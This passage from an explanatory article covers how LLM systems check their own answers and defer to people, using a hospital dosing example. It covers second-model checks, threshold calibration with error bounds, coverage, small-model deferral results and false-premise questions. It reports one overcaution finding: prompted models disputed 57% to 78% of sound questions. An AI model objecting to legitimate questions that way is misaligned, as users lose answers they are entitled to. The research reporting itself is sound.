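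The main drawback is the need for labelled data. The predictors were trained on up to 5,000 answers for the smaller models and 1,000 for Llama 3 70B and the GPT models. A predictor trained on one benchmark can work on another, with some loss. On Natural Questions with Llama 3 70B, a predictor trained on SQuAD had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for one trained on Natural Questions itself. Estimating the token probabilities from repeated replies reduced the AUROC by less than 0.02 in one test, but sampling ten replies to each of 50 questions would take 500 short calls per answer.

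### Calling a second model only for doubtful cases

A second model can supply information that the first one lacks, but calling it every time may be expensive. Xue and colleagues therefore use it only when the first model's samples show a middling amount of disagreement:

1. The program samples ten answers from the first model and measures how much they disagree.
2. If disagreement is below a lower threshold, it accepts the answer. If disagreement is above an upper threshold, it rejects the answer.
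3. Otherwise, it samples ten answers from the second model and accepts the original answer only if the two models' samples agree closely enough.

The experiments covered 20 pairs of models and three sets of factual questions. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, calling it for every question raised the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10. Calling it for 72% to 86.5% of questions, depending on the dataset, kept 95% of that gain but avoided only 13.5% to 28% of the calls. Calling it for 40% to 49% of questions kept 70% of the gain. Even a weaker second model could help, though it often worked best when called for only some questions.

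If the first model gives 270 mg ten times in the dosing example, the program accepts that answer at step 2 without calling the second model, even if the dose is wrong. A hospital could reduce this risk by also sending a random share of the confident answers to the second model. Either way, the hospital would need labelled questions to tune the method's thresholds. Xue and colleagues used 400, and found that the thresholds transferred well to other questions from the same dataset.

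### Setting a threshold

The hospital can set a threshold for any of these signals in four steps:

1. Use one labelled set to choose the prompts, the number of checks, any recalibration and the threshold.
2. Freeze all of these, along with the model version if the provider allows it.
3. Draw a fresh set of questions at random from those the service will receive. Run the whole system on them, count the wrong answers among those it accepts, and compute the exact binomial upper bound used earlier for the failure rate.
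4. Once the service is running, have people mark a random sample of accepted answers at regular intervals, and track the share of questions that the system accepts.

Suppose the fresh set has 400 questions, and the system accepts 200 answers, of which 6 are wrong. The observed error rate is 3%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 5.8%, so the threshold fails if the hospital's limit is 5%. With twice as much data and the same error rate (12 wrong out of 400 accepted), the bound would be about 4.8%, and the threshold would pass.

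The bound is too low if the hospital tries several thresholds on the fresh set and keeps the best. A Bonferroni correction for ten thresholds raises the bound for 6 wrong answers out of 200 to about 7.6%. The hospital needs no correction if it chose its threshold on the first set and tests only that one on the fresh set.

Skipping the second set and using the loosest threshold that met the limit on the first is not always safe. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to a published rule of this kind, in which the error rate exceeds the limit on average. Loosening a threshold doesn't always raise the measured error rate. A few correct answers in a row can bring it back under the limit by luck, and the rule picks out these lucky points. The paper's alternative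 first certifies a safe threshold on separate data, then loosens it by a limited amount. Its guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so it is weaker than a bound for the particular threshold that a hospital ends up using.

Even a valid bound applies to the accepted answers as a group. Answers that barely pass, or that are about one particular medicine, may be wrong much more often than the rest.

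Tracking the acceptance rate in step 4 requires no labels, and a sudden change in it suggests that the questions or the model have changed. Follow-up questions might help show whether the model has changed. Sam and colleagues used them to distinguish quantized versions of two small Llama models from the full-precision versions, with an AUROC of at least 0.97.

### Why coverage matters

Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. In the example it is 200 out of 400, or 50%, so a pharmacist must handle the other half. An error rate means little without coverage, because a system can usually lower its error rate by answering only the easiest questions.

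For this reason, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares methods at the same coverage. The choice of coverage can decide which method looks better. In Phalod's test of Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, answering the half of the questions with the highest self-verification scores gave an error rate of 12.1%, against 14.8% for the simple baseline. At 80% coverage the baseline was ahead, with 23.5% against 27.1%. (The two methods did not always choose the same options, so the comparison isn't only between scores.)

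### Certified deferral in small models

Shen's August 2026 study applied a procedure of this kind to 11 open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model stated a confidence with its answer, and the system deferred to a person if the confidence was below the threshold. Shen used 200 labelled questions each from ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA. Shen issued a threshold only if the upper bound on the error rate, corrected for the number of possible thresholds, was within the limit.

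In the version of TruthfulQA that Shen used, the correct option was always the first, so a model that always chose the first option would have scored 100%. Shen shuffled the options before using the data.

With a limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark received a threshold:

| Model and benchmark | Coverage on test questions | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
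| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC-Challenge | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Challenge | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 43.6% | 14.2% |

With a limit of 10%, none did, even though the best model's error rate was 8.1%. The main reason is the small number of labelled questions. If the correction covers 20 thresholds, a system that accepts all 200 answers can pass only if 8 or fewer (4%) are wrong. A stricter threshold could help if it removed most of the errors, but stated confidence predicted errors poorly, with a highest AUROC of 0.655. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every combination, although accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%.

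Thresholds also transferred poorly. For five of the models, Shen applied thresholds chosen on ARC-Challenge to TruthfulQA, and all five exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating on TruthfulQA reduced the excess for Gemma3-12B from 12.6 points to 0.9, but coverage fell from 99% to 35%. For Llama3.1-8B, the excess stayed at about 30 points because the model's confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

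### Questions that have no answer

All these signals aim to detect wrong answers, but some questions can't be answered correctly as asked. If a parent asks for a dose without giving the child's weight, it would be a mistake to give any single dose. A question can also rest on a false premise, as when a parent asks how often to repeat a medicine that doctors give only once.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) shows that a model's confidence in its answer is a poor guide to whether the question has a false premise. Five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters were tested on 1,000 real questions from an online forum, half of which had false premises. The models' confidence separated the two halves with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound reached 0.67 at best. Signals from inside the models reached up to 0.78, but a user who can only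 query the model can't obtain them.

Simply prompting models to look out for false premises made them object to too many sound questions. Llama-3.1-8B disputed 74% of the false premises but also 57% of the sound questions, and Qwen2.5-7B disputed 76% and 78%, respectively.

Wagner therefore sets separate limits on the share of unanswerable questions the system answers and the share of wrong answers it lets through. The system answers only if two scores, one for the question and one for the answer, both pass their thresholds. As in the procedure above, Wagner tunes the thresholds, freezes them and tests them on fresh data. The fresh data contained only 18 to 22 wrong answers per model, too few to support a limit below 50% on the share of wrong answers let through.

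The hospital can handle many unanswerable questions more easily by checking them before the model answers. A program can check that the question names a medicine on the list and gives a weight, and ask the parent for the missing detail if it doesn't. Questions with false premises are harder to catch this way, so the test set should include some.

### What to report

A report of a self-verification result should state:

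- the model version, date, prompts and sampling settings
- the number of checks per answer and their total cost
- where the questions came from, and who or what judged the answers
- the accuracy of a single answer and of a majority vote at the same cost
- how the tester chose the threshold, on which data, and how many thresholds they tried on the final set
- the coverage, the number of accepted answers, how many of them were wrong, and the upper bound with its confidence level
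- the calibration error, if the report presents scores as probabilities
- the results on unanswerable questions, separately from wrong answers
- what happens to the questions that the system does not answer
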